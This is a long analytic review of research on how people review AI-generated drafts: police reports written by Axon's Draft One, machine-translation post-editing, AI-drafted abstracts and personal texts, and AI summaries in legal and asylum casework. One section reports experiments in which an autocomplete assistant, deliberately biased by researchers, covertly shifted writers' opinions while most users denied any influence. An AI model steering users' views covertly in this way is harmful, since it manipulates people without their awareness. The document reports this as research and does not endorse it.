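Under Utah's law, a reader learns that AI was involved in a report but not which parts it affected. In February 2026, the state senate voted 28 to 0 for a bill on the subject. One version would have made agencies state whether they require each safeguard or let employees turn it off. The House returned the bill in March without passing it, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

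California's law deals with the main problem and also provides that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. If an officer corrects an error in the draft, a lawyer should therefore not be able to present that error as an earlier version of his story. At the time, Draft One kept no record of who wrote what, so EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save evidence of the drafts themselves. Axon's May 2026 guide lists a report on the retention of original drafts, so the company has apparently changed the product.

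California's police are therefore accumulating the data needed to estimate *c* properly. Researchers could sample cases, compare each first draft with the recording to find its errors, and count how many the officer removed. The drafts would also show whether officers add things they saw but did not say, though not what an officer remembered before reading the draft.

### Contaminated memory and the surviving record

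The ACLU post argues that the contamination of memory has no solution, even in theory. Once an officer has read a fluent account of an incident, neither he nor anyone else can reliably separate what he remembers from what he read. When he testifies in court, he may be repeating the draft.

On the Just Science podcast, Adams argues that officers who review reports instead of writing them will very likely also recall less. His example is a sergeant who, after a year, would remember a report he wrote better than another officer's report that he had only read. The comparison doesn't fit AI drafts well, because the sergeant was not at the other officer's incident, while an officer who edits a report about his own arrest can remember the arrest itself. The generation effect gives Adams's argument some support, but none of these studies tested whether officers who had used a draft remembered less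 months after an incident.

The reply to the civil-liberties objection is that an officer's unaided memory is also poor. Gilbert had forgotten the colour of the car, and a report he wrote alone would have left it out. The recording also survives, so a court can check the draft against it, which it could never do with an officer's memory.

Footage could already contaminate an officer's memory before AI drafting. Some departments let officers watch their recordings before they write, and Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* warns that watching a replay can change what people remember without their noticing. Watching the footage was one of the safeguards that worked for Spearing's participants, but an officer who uses it to remove a false detail also makes his memory less independent of the recording.

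Which argument is stronger depends on what the report is for. Porter, in *Police recruits' perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage*, draws a distinction that applies equally well to AI drafts. A report meant to give a full account of an incident will probably have more detail if the officer reviews the footage than if he relies on memory alone. But if the report is meant to show what he noticed and thought at the time, reviewing the footage may bring his account into line with the video.

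The reply is convincing for the colour of a car, but not for the officer's reasons. Adams and colleagues note that a Draft One narrative typically includes a section on the basis for suspicion or probable cause. The model has to write that section from what people said aloud. Suppose an officer stopped a man on a vague hunch, and the draft explains that the man gave inconsistent answers. The recording will confirm the answers, but it can't show that the officer thought nothing of them until he read the draft. After a few months, the officer may not know that himself.

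The recording is also useful for correcting errors only if somebody plays it. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by the legal scholar Ferguson, examines how AI drafts affect minor cases. These cases involve very little investigation, so the report may be the only account that anyone reads closely.

But the claim that the problem has no solution even in theory is too strong. An officer could write or dictate what he remembers before he sees the footage or the draft, and the department could keep that account. Upturn proposes a two-step process of this kind for footage, and Adams wants officers to start with their own notes and let the AI work from those. The saved account would not stop a draft from altering the officer's memory later, but a court could compare his testimony with it.

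Draft One comes close to collecting the officer's own account, because it prompts him to type or dictate details before it writes the narrative. He has already seen the software's suggestions by then, and they might influence what he enters. Axon doesn't store those entries, and California law requires departments to keep the AI's first draft but not what the officer entered.

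## Translators correcting machine translation

Translators have corrected machine drafts for decades, a task they call post-editing. The translator usually sees the source and the draft on the same screen, and edits the draft until it is accurate and reads well. Someone translating from scratch must understand each source sentence before writing anything, but a post-editor can read the draft first and use the source only to check it. Researchers have recorded translators' eye movements and keystrokes during both tasks. In some experiments they removed the source, which shows what errors people can find from the draft alone.

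### Less time on the source

In *The Process of Post-Editing*, Carl, Dragsted and colleagues (2011) had seven translators correct Google's Danish translations of three English news texts. The researchers compared the results with translations of the same texts that people had made from scratch for an earlier experiment. The table gives averages per text.

| Measure | Translating from scratch | Post-editing |
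|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the source | 101 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Time looking at the translation | 163 seconds | 247 seconds |
| Fixations on the source | 420 | 334 |
| Total working time | 7 min 52 s | 7 min 35 s |

The post-editors looked at the source almost as often as the translators did, but each look averaged about 0.13 seconds, compared with the translators' 0.24. Carl and colleagues infer that translating from scratch involves a deeper understanding of the source. That is plausible, but they did not test anyone's understanding. The post-editors were hardly ignoring the source, since 43 seconds is roughly enough to read a text of about 850 characters once. The translators may have spent some of their extra minute finding their place again after typing. The study was a small pilot, and none of the post-editors had significant experience of post-editing.

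Volkart, Girletti and colleagues, in *Source or Target First?*, tested whether it matters which text people see first. Twenty translation students in Geneva post-edited a news article that DeepL had translated from English into French or Italian. For half the article, the screen showed each source segment first, and the student clicked to reveal the draft. For the other half, the draft came first. Students spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the source before opening the draft, but when the draft came first, they spent 57.8 seconds on it before opening the source. By then most had started editing or looking things up, and some had finished the segment.

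Despite this large difference in behaviour, the students corrected 50.5% of the errors when the source came first and 50.0% when the draft did. Pesapane similarly found that reading the mammogram first made almost no difference, although a four-second reading is a much weaker form of source-first review than a recorded judgement. The students did make slightly more optional changes when they saw the source first, about four more over a 540-word article, so they were apparently a little less attached to the draft's wording.

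Having a computer read the source aloud may work better. Volkart and colleagues cite research in which people corrected translations better, especially for accuracy, when they heard the source as they worked. A reviewer who hears the source while looking at the draft doesn't have to remember it.

### Correcting a translation without the source

In monolingual post-editing, people correct a machine translation without reading the source text, much as a doctor might sign a discharge summary without opening the record. Koehn (2010) tested this with ten people who did not know the source languages. Using output from the machine translation systems of the time, they translated 35% of Arabic sentences and 28% of Chinese sentences correctly. The standard was strict. Nitzke (2016) points out in *Monolingual post-editing* that the evaluators accepted only two-thirds of the professional translations.

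In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) gave 48 Finnish students machine translations of two English articles, without the originals, to see which errors they could repair. The students edited 1,036 sentences, and 49.8% of these ended up with the right meaning, including some that were already right in the draft. Of the 763 edited sentences whose meaning was wrong in the draft, the students repaired 303, or 40%. They also changed the meaning of 60 correct sentences.

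Broken grammar was often easy to repair. When the machine gave an adjective the wrong ending in a sentence about a spider, 11 of 12 students corrected the sentence. General knowledge helped too. One draft garbled a sentence about a director who tried to ban mobile phones from the factory floor, and all 12 students who saw it worked out what he had done.

Missing words were much harder for the students. One English sentence reported that people who are given unlimited cheap or free calls do not make many more of them. The draft dropped ten words, so the first half became "even when people are called" and the second half no longer named what does not increase. The students could see that the second half lacked a subject, but nothing showed them that the first half was also wrong, and none of them changed it. Mistranslated idioms caused similar trouble. The machine turned "decade and a half"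 into "quite a decade", and nobody guessed that the original meant 15 years.

In Nitzke's own experiment, 12 professional translators and 12 translation students each produced German versions of six short English texts: two from scratch, two by post-editing with the source and two by post-editing without it. Nitzke separated superficial errors, which a reader can detect in the translation alone, from content errors, which a reader can detect only by comparing the translation with the source.

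| Average errors per text | From scratch | Post-editing with the source | Post-editing without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Content | 0.61 | 0.30 | 2.23 |

When participants post-edited without the source, their German was equally clean, but they made over seven times as many content errors as when they had it. For example, one English sentence is about China's close links with the Sudanese government, which "includes one minister charged with crimes against humanity". In one participant's German version, the government "was invited to a ministerial meeting on crimes against humanity".

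The confusion probably comes from the German word *geladen*, which can mean "charged", like a battery, or "invited". The participant seems to have found it near the word for "minister" and built a sensible sentence around the two. Someone checking only the German would find nothing wrong, because the grammar is correct, governments do attend such meetings, and the International Criminal Court, which the sentence names as the organiser, deals with such crimes. They would have to check the English to see that an accusation had become an invitation. If the machine's clause was garbled, the editing also removed the only sign of a problem that the next reader might have noticed.

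The same distinction applies to other drafts. A discharge summary that gives a patient's age as 740 has a superficial error, and one that leaves out his fall on day four has a content error. A well-written summary may contain only content errors.

Experience as a translator did not help with content errors in Nitzke's experiment, but knowledge of the subject might. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a study by Schwartz in which a subject expert worked without the source. The expert confidently corrected 87% of the sentences, and 96% of those corrections were appropriate when checked against the source. These figures come from only one person.

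### Fluent drafts give fewer clues

Most of the drafts in these experiments came from older systems, and editors could often tell from the clumsy sentences that something was wrong. Neural machine translation, which learns to translate whole sentences, made drafts much more fluent. Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment in which college students post-edited a machine translation, using the same source text but a neural draft. The final texts contained fewer errors than in 2014, but the students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the draft.

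This doesn't necessarily mean the students read less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor catches 80% of superficial errors and 20% of content errors. An old draft has 20 superficial errors and 10 content errors, so she catches 18 of the 30, or 60%. A newer draft has five superficial errors and the same 10 content errors. She catches six of the 15, or 40%, and leaves nine errors instead of 12. The share she catches (*c*) falls and the final text improves, although she works in the same way.

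Large language models can also rephrase a sentence so naturally that a change in its meaning is hard to notice. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a simple request for a translation and once with a request for varied, natural French that avoided copying English constructions. Twelve Master's students each post-edited one of the two drafts.

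| Measure | Plain draft | More natural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors students left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors students corrected successfully | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The more natural draft started with seven fewer errors than the plain one, but the students who edited it left an average of 17 untouched, compared with 15 for the plain draft. Counting failed corrections as well, about 20 of the original errors remained in the natural version and 22 in the plain one, so the gap had shrunk from seven errors to about two.

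The editorial mentioned a war "that has horrified European populations", but the natural draft left out "European" and said only that the war had deeply shocked public opinion. Three of the six students failed to restore the word. The French phrase is idiomatic and complete without it, so they could have noticed the omission only by checking the English.

Only six students edited each draft, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Among those who edited the plain draft, one left about 29% of the errors untouched and another about 77%, so one or two careless students could have changed a group's average considerably. The two drafts also contained different errors, and the annotators sometimes considered those in the natural draft more serious.

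Students also make unnecessary changes to fluent drafts. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) studied 20 students who used ChatGPT-4.5 to translate a short German news text about inflation into Spanish and then edited the result. The students tended to trust fluent sentences that subtly distorted the meaning. But of the 132 errors and changes recorded, 21% were new errors the students introduced and 28% were acceptable rewordings of passages that were already adequate. The students' German was weaker than the course required, closer to intermediate level, which would have made checking the source harder.

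An eye-tracking experiment suggests a possible reason why fluent errors survive. Zhang, Yao and Li (2026), in *Reading to Translate or Translating to Read?*, recorded 26 student translators working between Chinese and English, both from scratch and by editing GPT-4o drafts. The time they spent reading the translation depended on how predictable its words were within that language, while how predictable the words were given the source had no significant effect. If people slow down mainly for surprising phrases, they are unlikely to reread a fluent mistranslation. However, this pattern comes from both tasks combined and was not significant for post-editing alone.

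Software could try to replace the missing clues by highlighting words that are likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested such highlights with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. The effect depended on the subject of the text, the language and how fast the editor worked, so highlights are not a general remedy. They could also encourage editors to skip unmarked words, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid failed to announce.

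### Equal quality, but closer to the machine

The case for post-editing is strong for professionals who can see the source. Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, found that it reduced professional translators' working time by 63% and their keystrokes by 59%. In the Danish pilot, it saved only 17 seconds per text, which could have been chance. Evaluators there ranked the post-edited sentences slightly higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and the evaluators often disagreed with one another.

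Nitzke's figures are better evidence that drafts can improve accuracy. Participants who had both the draft and the source made about half as many content errors as those who translated from scratch (0.30 compared with 0.61 per text). Nitzke suggests that people translate more freely when they start from scratch, and sometimes change the meaning. A literal draft may keep them closer to the source's meaning.

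The same closeness also weakens the style. *Post-editese* (2019) found, across three datasets covering five translation directions, that post-edited texts were simpler and more standardised than human translations and kept more features of the source language. Scourneau and De Faria Pires note that later studies have produced conflicting results. In their own experiment, the students' editing removed any significant difference in sentence structure between the plain and natural versions but barely affected the variety of the vocabulary. The ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.506 to 0.503 in the plain version and from 0.534 to 0.530 in the natural one.

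Translations can be equal in quality even when some stay closer to the machine's wording. An evaluator who reads one sentence has no reason to mark down an ordinary, correct phrase, but counting words across a whole collection will show that translators kept the same phrases repeatedly. This closeness doesn't show that translators failed to check the draft, and the same is true of the Seoul physicians who kept much of the AI's wording.

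It is less certain whether this holds for professionals correcting drafts from large language models. The low correction rates for neural and GPT drafts all come from students with little practice in post-editing, and none of those experiments gave professionals the same drafts. There is even less evidence on what students learn from post-editing. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2025 study by Schumacher in which students used a less varied vocabulary and kept closer to the source's sentence structure when they post-edited than when they translated from scratch. This finding describes texts the students produced with a draft in front of them. Testing whether post-editing had changed their own ability would require having them translate a new text without a draft.

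## Writers revising AI text

People also use AI to draft texts that, unlike translations, should express their own findings, feelings or opinions. Editing such a draft can bring it closer to what the writer would have written alone. The draft can also change what the writer thinks, and she may not notice.

### Scientific abstracts by a person or an AI

For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues set up a mock computer science conference. They had GPT-4o extract the passages an abstract would need from each of 45 published papers, then write a new abstract from those passages. They randomly assigned 297 people with a computing background, most of them students, to edit either the published abstracts or the AI's. About half of each group knew whether a person or an AI had written the abstracts.

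Each person edited three abstracts with the extract alongside. Three reviewers, who did not know the source, compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether to accept it. The editors had a reason to try hard because their $15 fee would double if the reviewers accepted the abstract that a computer picked at random from their three.

| Original abstract | Editor knew the source | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
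|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors did not know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in an AI abstract than in a human one. Learning that a person had written the abstract reduced their editing by a similar amount, perhaps because they were reluctant to interfere with an expert's work. They did not edit AI abstracts significantly more or less when they learned the source. Hazra and colleagues conclude that editors changed AI abstracts more when they knew the source, but by the paper's own averages, editors changed them slightly less.

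One editor who knew the text came from an AI told the researchers, "I still double check anything from AI." Yet the editors who knew this made the fewest changes. They may have checked carefully and found little to correct, since edit distance measures only the changes people make. Individual editors also differed widely. Those with doctorates, contrary to the general pattern, changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

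Reviewers accepted heavily edited abstracts more often, but none of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant, and the scoring rule may have contributed to this pattern. Reviewers scored each abstract from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning as good as the published version, and only scores above 50 counted as votes to accept. An unedited human abstract was identical to the published version and deserved exactly 50, so editors who left a good text alone were at a disadvantage.

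The editors were more confident in the AI abstracts partly because those abstracts read more smoothly. They rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human abstracts 68, and adjusting for this roughly halved the difference in confidence. But the editors rated both readability and confidence after editing, so a general liking for an abstract could have raised both ratings.

An experiment by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, suggests that polished prose also makes reviewers less critical. The company had 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. Reviewers who read an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second.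 Labelling the polished version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback removed most of the effect.

Atlassian doesn't publish the detection rates behind these percentages. Reviewers read the polished version 31% more slowly but spent 62% more time on it, so it was apparently also longer, and length alone could have made the flaws harder to find.

### How much of the draft survives

Pangram, a program that detects AI text, still classified most of the AI abstracts in the mock conference as AI-written after people had edited them. The edits changed that classification for only 18% of the abstracts when editors did not know the source, and for 23% when they did.

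In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, either without AI or with its help at one stage: planning, drafting or revising. Help at any stage weakened people's sense that the essay was theirs. Help with planning had only a small effect, while help with drafting had the largest, even though the AI worked from the participant's own outline. Essays with more of the AI's text and ideas were better.

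*Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online lesson about working with AI, also reports that participants in the experiment who edited an AI draft changed it more than other participants changed their own prose. Even so, about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained.

The survival rate shows that people removed little of the AI's wording, but it doesn't measure how much they added. A 250-word draft contains 246 overlapping five-word sequences, and replacing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks five of them, so someone could lose 10% of the sequences by replacing only five scattered words. But inserting a new paragraph between two sentences breaks only four sequences, however long the paragraph is.

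People who edited their own prose changed even less than the participants who edited AI drafts, so the participants' light editing doesn't show that they deferred to the AI. They may have left most of the text alone because it looked finished, and people can anchor on a draft in this way whoever wrote it.

The participants' estimates of how much the AI contributed are more worrying. They unsurprisingly credited it with 56.9% of the text, but they also credited it with 26.9% of the ideas, although they had written the outline themselves. Some may have found it hard to separate an idea from the sentence that expressed it. But an AI also has to add reasons, examples and connections when it turns an outline into prose. If a doctor's outline says only that she stopped a drug, the AI may add a plausible reason that she never gave. She can correct the sentence if she notices it, because she knows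 why she stopped the drug, but a colleague signing the letter for her may not be able to.

### Sounding like oneself

Writers may not notice how much of the AI's style remains after they edit a draft. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people as they wrote wedding vows, apology letters and other texts for which personal style mattered to them. Participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed details to include, then edited a draft of about 150 words that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from the list.

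The researchers compared styles using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. Editing partly worked by this measure, bringing the drafts 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' g) closer to the participant's unaided writing. It also brought them closer to that participant's style than to anyone else's, so people were doing more than removing obvious signs of AI.

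But the edited texts remained much closer to the AI's writing than to the participant's own (g = 1.43). They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than anything the participant had written alone. Yet participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written unaided, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19).

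The program probably exaggerates the gap. Each participant did different tasks with and without AI, so the program might be comparing someone's edited wedding vows with their unaided apology. An unaided text could also be as short as 150 characters, which gives the program little text to analyze. The program may also identify writers partly by habits, such as where they put commas, that they don't consider part of their voice. If so, a bride isn't wrong to be happy with her edited vows.

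After the experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit AI drafts when personal style mattered. If people in other jobs judge their drafts the same way, a reviewer's sense that she has made a text her own is weak evidence that she has changed much of it.

### Misremembering whose idea it was

People who write with a chatbot may not remember a week later which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 participants each produced 40 ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and a sentence explaining each idea. Sometimes they had to take the idea, the sentence or both from a chatbot. The table shows how often they later recognised a sentence as one they had worked on, and how often they correctly identified the source of its idea.

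| Idea | Sentence | Recognised the sentence | Identified the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 98% | 92% |
| Own | AI | 95% | 64% |
| AI | Own | 97% | 38% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% |

When participants had explained an AI's idea in their own words, they usually claimed the idea as theirs. They correctly credited the AI only 38% of the time, well below the 50% they would have got by guessing. The test showed them only the sentence, so many probably recognised their own wording and assumed the idea was theirs too. A reviewer who thoroughly rewrites a draft could likewise remember the AI's conclusion as one she had reached herself from the evidence.

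Participants were also less likely to recognise sentences that the AI had written, particularly when it had supplied the idea as well. This fits the generation effect. But when participants used the AI, they could only copy its text and delete parts of it, so the result may exaggerate how much a careful editor forgets. The result also concerns memory of what they had produced, and they had no source document.

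### Suggestions that move opinions

An AI can influence a writer's opinion without supplying any of her text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed this in two experiments with 2,582 people, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had set up the AI to favour testing.

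In a survey afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions favoured testing more than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who had accepted none of the suggestions. This group was self-selected, so it may have differed from the rest to begin with. But people who reject arguments for testing presumably favour it less than average, which would tend to hide a shift in its favour.

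Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and their opinions moved less. The information in the suggestions therefore can't fully explain the effect. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or they may have recalled the AI's arguments more easily because they had worked with them while writing. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

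The second experiment had a stronger design because the researchers had recorded its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks beforehand. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Only those who had the biased assistant shifted their opinions towards its position. Most of them thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

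The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

No source document could settle these questions, and the researchers measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing. A discharge summary consists mostly of facts that a doctor can look up. But a reviewer also has to make judgements, such as whether a patient can cope at home, and a slanted draft could influence those judgements in much the same way. A general warning that AI drafts may be biased would probably do little to prevent this.

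As with Pesapane's radiologists, giving their own view first did not protect these participants. But they had given it weeks earlier and could not see their answers as they wrote. A reviewer with her own notes beside the draft would at least have a chance to notice any difference between the two.

### Writing first, then using AI

Writers seem to keep more of a sense of ownership when they write first and the AI revises. *PeerPen* (2026) describes interviews with people who used an AI tool to write supportive replies in online mental health communities. Two felt that they were cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them thought it would have worked better if the AI had refined what they had written. Another participant felt most ownership when they wrote first and the AI refined their text.

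In an experiment published in March 2026, Lee, Yin and colleagues compared copying AI text with drafting first. They randomly assigned 269 professionals to write a short text for their occupation without AI, copy an AI's text, or write a draft and then improve it with AI. Everyone then did a second task without AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that copying reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%. It also reduced their confidence in working without AI, and how meaningful they found the work, by nearly 10%. People who had drafted first gave much the same answers as people who had not used AI.

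People who copied in the first task reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction than people who wrote by hand. But after the second task, they were 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written by hand both times. Someone who has just copied a good text may judge their own next effort harshly, even if it is no worse than usual.

The experiment measured ownership, confidence and meaning, but not understanding. The session took 20 to 30 minutes, so the "lasting" loss of confidence was observed only until the end of the second task. More importantly for reviewers, no group edited an AI draft. Drafting first was better than copying, but copying involves much less work than checking and correcting a text.

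Gero's participants edited AI drafts and felt less ownership than people who had AI help with revision. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), an earlier experiment, also found less ownership when ChatGPT generated the content than when it assisted a person who wrote it. So it is fairly well established that people feel more attached to a text they drafted themselves.

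This attachment can affect what people do. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes a study by Chi and colleagues in which people either wrote personal goals or retyped goals an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were rated much higher for quality. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's goals. The sense of ownership accounted for about a third of the difference.

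Likewise, a doctor who feels that a discharge plan is hers may be more likely to follow it up, but also more likely to defend its mistakes. Drafting first also gives up some of the benefit of using AI. The same lesson cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals, in which access to a chatbot cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. For a routine email, those gains probably matter more than a feeling of ownership.

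### Owning a text and knowing its source

A writer can feel ownership of a text without knowing its source, or know the source without feeling ownership, as when a doctor who knows a patient well reads a colleague's letter about him. This distinction hardly mattered in most of these experiments because the writers were the source. Baumler's participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts they edited, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". They could do this from memory because they had made up the details. A doctor who took over the ward two days ago can't correct an account of a patient's first week from memory.

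*Delegated Minds* (2026) reports an experiment with 138 people in which those who wrote with an AI assistant scored lower on "object knowledge" than those who wrote by hand. In the theory of psychological ownership, the object is the thing a person might feel she owns, so here the term refers to knowledge of the text. A writer who knows her text well can defend it better, but she may still not know what it leaves out.

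Only the mock conference gave editors a separate source to check, and even that was an extract GPT-4o had chosen from each paper. Hazra and colleagues told the editors to read it before editing, so the experiment was close to source-first review. But nobody asked the editors about the research afterwards, and the reviewers compared the editors' abstracts with the published abstracts instead of the papers. A few questions about each study's methods and results would have shown whether editors who changed less also knew less about the research.

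## Lawyers, caseworkers and researchers reviewing documents with AI help

Lawyers, asylum caseworkers and researchers often read a document in order to decide something about it, such as whether a lawsuit has merit or which topics an interview covers. An AI system can add a summary, highlighting or suggested labels. Because this text is usually only an aid to the decision, edit distance is little use as a measure. The important questions are whether the aid changes the decision and whether the reader still learns enough from the document to decide well.

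### A summary and highlighting for law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two aids on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit by setting out the plaintiff's claims, and answered questions about their contents, such as which state a debt collector's address for service was in. Finally, students rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win and explained why. They had no time limit and could search the complaint as they answered.

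One aid was a one-sentence AI summary. For the debt case, the summary was that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information. The other aid was blue shading on the complaint, a by-product of the same model, with darker shading on words that had influenced the summary more. The researchers randomly assigned students to have one aid, both or neither.

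Students with only the highlighting averaged just under 16 minutes, compared with just over 22 minutes for students without AI, a saving of 30%. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both aids appeared slower than those with only the highlighting, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. Neither aid changed students' ratings of the plaintiff's case, the length of their explanations or how often they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

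The summary probably did little because it was so short. As in the comprehension tests on general readers, a summary's effect depends heavily on the share of tested facts it includes (*k*). A one-sentence summary has no room for details such as a debt collector's address, so students still had to find nearly every answer in the complaint. Highlighting is on the source itself and can help people find their place in it.

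Nielsen and colleagues doubt that the shading simply pointed students to the answers, because students who had it were no more accurate on questions whose answers were shaded. That test is weak because students could take as long as they needed, so a useful pointer would mainly have made them faster. The researchers recorded when students answered each question, so they could check whether the shaded answers came sooner. In a companion paper, they found that highlighting did not change how students divided their time among the parts of a complaint, which is some evidence that students weren't reading only the shaded passages.

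The experiment is less informative about errors. The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged ready to publish, which was true of 58 of the 100 they considered, so nobody had to notice a bad summary. The accuracy tests could also rule out only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although their agreement guaranteed academic freedom.

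The researchers also didn't take the complaints away and ask the students what they remembered. A footnote gives a small hint of what such a test might find. The researchers had varied the plaintiff's name in the third complaint, and two people who later tried the task could neither recall the name nor guess it. People who search a document for particular answers may learn little else about it, with or without AI.

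### Summaries of asylum interviews

In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested AI summaries of asylum interview transcripts. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and a caseworker uses it to decide whether someone can stay in the country. Some caseworkers in the pilot received a summary as well as the transcript. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases handled with a summary and 95 without one.

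Caseworkers with a summary took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review the transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers logged their own times. The Home Office chose the two participating units because they were available, so the time saved elsewhere could be quite different.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers thought the missing references were why they had saved little time. Of the 26 people who answered the main survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

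Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution for real claims, but it means the pilot, like the law-school experiment, mostly tested summaries someone had already approved. The pilot therefore doesn't show what share of a summary's errors caseworkers would catch (*c*).

The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group using its ordinary quality checks, and a similar proportion passed in both. None of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. But the evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed, so a modest increase in bad decisions could easily have gone unnoticed. Caseworkers also said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, since most people in the autocomplete experiments denied an influence that the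 researchers could measure.

A better test would give the same transcript to several caseworkers, some with a summary and some without. Suppose a woman says on page 34 of the transcript that police searched her sister's flat after she fled, and the summary leaves this out. The researchers could count how many caseworkers in each group took the search into account, and check whether those who didn't were more likely to refuse her claim. Comparing pass rates across different cases can't isolate the effect of one omission.

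Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool went into wider use in April 2026, and that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (22%) failed. The Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation that obtained the documents, found in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

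The 22% and the pilot's 9% may not be comparable. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so summaries could now fail for faults that the pilot's specialists would have allowed. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, almost every summary now reaches a caseworker without a specialist's check, whereas in the pilot specialists first removed the summaries they considered faulty.

Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the summarising tool and a companion tool for searching country policy could be unlawful, and point out that both generate new text instead of only retrieving existing text. Open Rights Group also found that claimants are not told when AI has summarised their case. Illingworth notes that claimants can correct the interview record, but they can't correct a summary they never see. The campaign group wants the government to suspend the tools, according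 to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

The department replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The department says it monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector had earlier found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied", and has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year.

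Much of this disagreement depends on how caseworkers save the 23 minutes. If they still read the whole transcript and use the summary only to navigate it, they have a reasonable chance of noticing the summary's errors. If they save the time by skipping pages, they may miss the search of the sister's flat. The pilot measured how long caseworkers spent on transcripts, but not how much of each transcript they read.

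### Suggested topics and wrong suggestions

Researchers face a similar choice when they sort large collections of text, a task known as annotation. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two experts listed topics on their own, and two did so with a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. The first pair came up with 27 topics between them, while the second ended up with 12 and mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones.

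All four experts then discussed their lists and agreed on 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these, including policing and surveillance, which took up little of the interviews but which the experts firmly wanted to keep. With only two people in each group, the groups' topic counts could differ for many reasons. Still, the missing topics show why a suggested list can be a poor starting point, since experts who mainly edit it may never think of what it leaves out.

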